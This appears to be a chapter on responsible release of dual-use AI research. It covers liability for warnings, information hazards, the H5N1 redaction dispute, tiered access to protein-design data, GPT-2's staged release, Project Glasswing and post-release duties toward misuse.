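### A warning as evidence

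A sincere warning creates a different problem for the researcher, because it shows that she foresaw the fraud. Her foresight matters most if she is charged with recklessness and less if she is sued for ordinary negligence. It could also expose her to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when a defendant knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

Warning the public that her model could be used for fraud does not necessarily make a researcher more responsible for that fraud. Suppose a colleague foresaw just as much fraud, wrote nothing down and released a similar model. He knew what she knew and did less about it, so he is, if anything, more to blame, though a lawyer would find that harder to prove.

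Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a victim cannot prove carelessness by pointing to a precaution that the defendant took after the injury. Without the rule, people might hesitate to make things safer. The rule would protect a researcher who strengthens her warning after a first theft, if the victim of that theft sues her. It does not cover a warning that she printed before anyone was hurt, or a suit over a theft that happened after she strengthened the warning.

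### The incentive not to investigate

Ramakrishnan is more concerned about what developers do before they have anything to warn about. A company that investigates its model's risks can present its records as proof of care, but the same records may help a victim's lawyer show that the model caused the harm and that the company knew it could.

A hypothetical example shows how this can discourage testing. Suppose a company that releases a dangerous model has a 10% chance of losing a lawsuit and paying $1 million in compensation. If its own tests had revealed the danger, the jury would add $3 million in punitive damages. The company's expected cost is $100,000 if it never tests, and $400,000 if it tests, finds the danger and releases the model anyway. Removing the danger would avoid the lawsuit but cost $500,000. The company therefore saves money by not testing, even if removing the danger would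 have spared victims several million dollars in losses that they could never recover in court.

Lawyers know this problem from suits over toxic substances. But makers of chemicals and cars also answer to regulators, who can order them to run tests and report hazards. Ramakrishnan points out that AI developers face no comparable regulation, although the public relies on them to discover dangers that few outsiders can study. Strict liability would not solve the problem, because juries would still award higher damages against a company that had known of the danger.

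He suggests four changes that legislatures might consider:

- A developer that loses a suit would owe extra damages if it had not disclosed the harm or made reasonable efforts to discover it.
- It would also owe extra damages if it had not employed independent experts to look for risks of that kind.
- After a catastrophe, its officers and directors would be personally liable if it had employed no such experts.
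- They could also be liable if it had omitted a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the catastrophe.

All four depend on somebody winning a lawsuit, so they would do little about open-weight models, where victims often cannot tell which model the criminal used. Ramakrishnan himself doubts they would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate risks before any harm occurs, with officials or independent experts checking their work.

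His proposals also suit companies better than individuals. A doctoral student cannot hire auditors, and the threat of extra damages might only persuade her not to publish. It might help her more to extend the idea behind Rule 407 to honest risk assessments, so that victims could not use them in court. But that would deprive people with valid claims of good evidence, and careless developers would quickly learn to put damaging information in their risk assessments to keep it out of court.

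### Attention hazards

A warning can also give criminals ideas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards* reproduces his definitions of several kinds. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a data hazard. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to something is dangerous, even if it is already public.

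Repeating public information can do harm. Criminals have limited time, and when an expert warns about one paper out of thousands, they learn which one is worth reading. The scientists who turned a drug-discovery model toward poisons took this risk when they published their warning. The hazard is now small for voice cloning, because newspapers have reported on voice-cloning fraud for years. It is much greater when the researcher has thought of a misuse that no one else has.

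When someone can prevent the misuse, a researcher should usually tell them before she tells everyone. Computer security researchers routinely report a flaw privately to whoever maintains the software and publish it later. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the convention is to publish after 90 days or about 45 days after a fix becomes available, whichever comes first. The deadline matters because a company might never fix a flaw it could keep secret forever.

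### Withholding details from a paper

A public warning leaves everyone with the same access to the research. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) point out in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that researchers can also vary what they release, when, and to whom. In a dispute over bird flu, biologists tried to vary what they released and who received it.

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered the H5N1 influenza virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus did not spread between humans, but it had killed more than half of the few known to have caught it. American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, to review the papers before *Science* and *Nature*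 published them. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power over publication.

In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board wanted the journals to remove the information needed to repeat the experiments, because it thought the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* adds that authorised researchers were still supposed to receive everything.

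Sharing the details only with authorised people would have required somebody to choose those people and send them the details. Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that no good international mechanism existed for this and no agency was willing to do it. After a meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The board then reviewed revised versions of the papers, concluded that the research was less dangerous than it had seemed, and reversed its advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

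The journals published the full details after a delay of several months. Nobody is known to have used the papers to cause harm, but that does not show whether redaction would have been worthwhile. The dispute probably drew more attention to the research. Fouchier had told a conference that he had made an airborne strain, and called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Months of argument over redaction then kept the virus in the news.

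### A committee to share the details

A later team found an organisation to do the job that nobody would take on in 2012. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch orders for dangerous genes. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether AI could redesign toxic proteins so that the software would miss them. heise online's *Study* reports that they used an open-source AI program to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems. The systems missed some of the variants.

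The team treated this as a security flaw. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team worked confidentially with screening companies and other organisations for 10 months to develop fixes, and waited until companies had widely adopted them before publishing the paper in October 2025.

Anyone can read the paper, but the team sorted the data and code into tiers by how dangerous they might be. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), controls access to them. Applicants must say who they are, who employs them and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The team also arranged for IBBIS to declassify material once the risk falls and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. It gave IBBIS an endowment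 to pay for all this.

The delay has the best evidence of benefit, because companies improved their screening before the weakness became public. The effect of the tiers is harder to judge, because the design programs are freely available and a skilled attacker could generate variants without applying to anyone. But *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) found that the programs of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it still worked and also escaped detection. The tiers therefore seem to have created some paperwork for honest researchers while protecting against a danger that was modest in 2025 but could grow as the programs improve.

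Similar arrangements now cover some AI models as well as data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes tiers of access based on each tool's risk. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already run trusted-user programmes for their biology models. A university could do the same for a voice model, but it would need people to review applications for as long as the model remained useful, which may be long after the researcher's grant ends.

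### GPT-2 and the value of a delay

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 mostly changed when the model became public. In February, OpenAI published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the larger ones from the public. It released the largest, with about 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes how outside research partners could study the withheld versions under legal agreements.

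OpenAI and its partners used the time to study the risks. A survey by partners at Cornell University found that people rated the credibility of text from the second-largest version of GPT-2 at 6.72 out of 10 and text from the largest at 6.91. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the largest version. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda.

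OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest version's text with about 95% accuracy, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. If a website received 10,000 reviews, 100 of them machine-written, and the detector misclassified 5% of each kind, it would catch 95 machine-written reviews and wrongly flag 495 genuine ones.

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some people had talked online about misusing GPT-2, but OpenAI's report attributed this to media coverage of the announcement, which would make it a mild case of Bostrom's attention hazard. There is no sign that the delay prevented any harm. GPT-2 was probably too weak to help criminals much, and anyone who wanted the full version could already use the Brown students' copy.

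Whittlestone and Ovadya report that some researchers considered the staged release of GPT-2 futile or a publicity stunt. They suggest that disagreements about restricted release are often about something more specific, such as whether the restriction will work or whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, relied on the second point when he told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. That is a reasonable defence of an experiment that delayed other researchers by nine months, but it also means that GPT-2 is weak evidence about whether staged release works when a model is truly dangerous.

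Staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased files secure. According to Solaiman, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, from the general public. It let selected organisations use the model to secure their systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the stated reason was to give the software industry time to prepare. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic Begins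 Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*). There were about 50 at first, and in June Anthropic announced that it was adding roughly 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Organisations that repaired their own software seem to have gained a lot. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

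The backlog grew over the following months. In November Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public register and counted 5,276 distinct, confirmed flaws. Only 217, about 4%, had a public fix (Poireault 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). This figure understates what Glasswing has achieved, since maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and Mozilla's repairs alone outnumber Garrity's total. But the reports do burden volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 did not describe a vulnerability.

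Each of these reports was a private warning to the right person, but most had not yet led to a known repair. People who receive thousands of warnings need help acting on them. Anthropic has since offered maintainers a tool for scanning their own code, though the maintainers still have to sort through the results.

Nobody knows how many attacks the restriction prevented. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a few unauthorised users reached the model on the day Anthropic announced the programme. The restriction was also short, because on 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. But Anthropic can still change those safeguards because it hosts the model.

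A researcher considering holding back a voice model for six months should ask banks what they would do with the time. The delay could prevent many thefts if banks used it to replace the checks that identify customers by voice, but it will mostly postpone the thefts if banks have no plan and no staff to make one.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Researchers can also publish a model for everyone under a licence that forbids certain uses. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion under a licence that banned harassment and the exploitation of children, among other things, and required anyone who passed on an altered version to keep the same restrictions. People still used the model to make sexual deepfakes.

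A licence works best on people who worry about being sued, and the stranger is already risking prison. The researcher will not find him if the police cannot, and if they do find him, her claim for breach of licence adds little to a charge of fraud. The mother probably could not enforce the licence, because she is not a party to it. Even the researcher might have trouble, since software licences usually rest on copyright and it is unclear whether copyright covers weights that a computer produced during training.

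Established companies usually obey licences, so a licence that bans cloning people without their consent could still stop a careless business from offering that service. The licence also gives a hosting site a clear reason to remove an altered version that someone has built for fraud.

Vague restrictions mainly inconvenience honest users. The programmer Douglas Crockford released software on condition that people use it "for Good, not Evil". This condition is unlikely to have deterred any criminal, but because of it Debian, a free operating system, classifies software under this licence as non-free. Many open-source developers object to any restriction on use, however clear, because their usual definition of open source forbids discriminating against fields of activity. A researcher who wants a restriction should name the specific acts it prohibits and not treat it as a substitute for controlling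 access.

### After the author learns of misuse

Commercial sellers can have a duty to warn people about a danger they discover after a sale. Under the Restatement, the duty depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether she can identify people who are unaware of it and reach them with a warning they can act on, and whether the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. The duty may not apply to a researcher who gives her model away, but it is sensible for her to consider the same factors.

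The researcher can warn banks and telephone companies even though she cannot identify everyone who downloaded the weights. After a theft, she may also know details that she could not have put in her paper, such as which version the thief used, how he obtained the recording, and what nearly exposed him. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* includes alerting affected parties among the responses to any misuse of GPT-2.

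Whether she should also restrict further downloads depends on whether the misuse shows that the risk is higher than she expected. In the earlier example on negligence, vetting applicants cost more than it saved if one downloader in 10,000 was a fraudster, but was worthwhile if one in 1,000 was. Suppose 20,000 people have downloaded the model and she expects another 80,000 to do so. Hearing of two fraudsters would match the one in 10,000 she expected. If she hears of 20, the true rate is probably at least one in 1,000, since many frauds go unreported, so vetting the next 80,000 is probably worthwhile.

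At that rate, the remaining downloaders would include 80 fraudsters, who would steal $8 million. Vetting would prevent 80% of this, or $6.4 million, if no copies were already in circulation. Even if half of the fraudsters it stopped found a copy elsewhere, it would prevent $3.2 million in theft, which is more than the inconvenience to honest users, about $2.4 million at $30 each. She should therefore start vetting, although it was reasonable not to at first. Vetting will prevent less theft as copies spread, so she should not wait until she is certain.

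The majority in *Arthur* doubted that an author commits a crime by leaving material up after she learns that a reader plans to misuse it. That doubt is a reason not to prosecute her, but it does not show that she may ignore the plan. If the misuse could kill people, she should take the file down while she investigates, even though some copies will survive. Honest users lose a little time, and she can restore the file if the report of the plan proves false.

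A researcher can respond to misuse only if she hears about it. During the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI said that malicious use of the second-largest version could change its plans for the largest, and it watched for signs of such use. A researcher working alone cannot monitor criminal forums, but she can publish an address for reports and read what people send. If she declines to do this because a lawyer might later ask what she knew, she protects herself by leaving others at greater risk.
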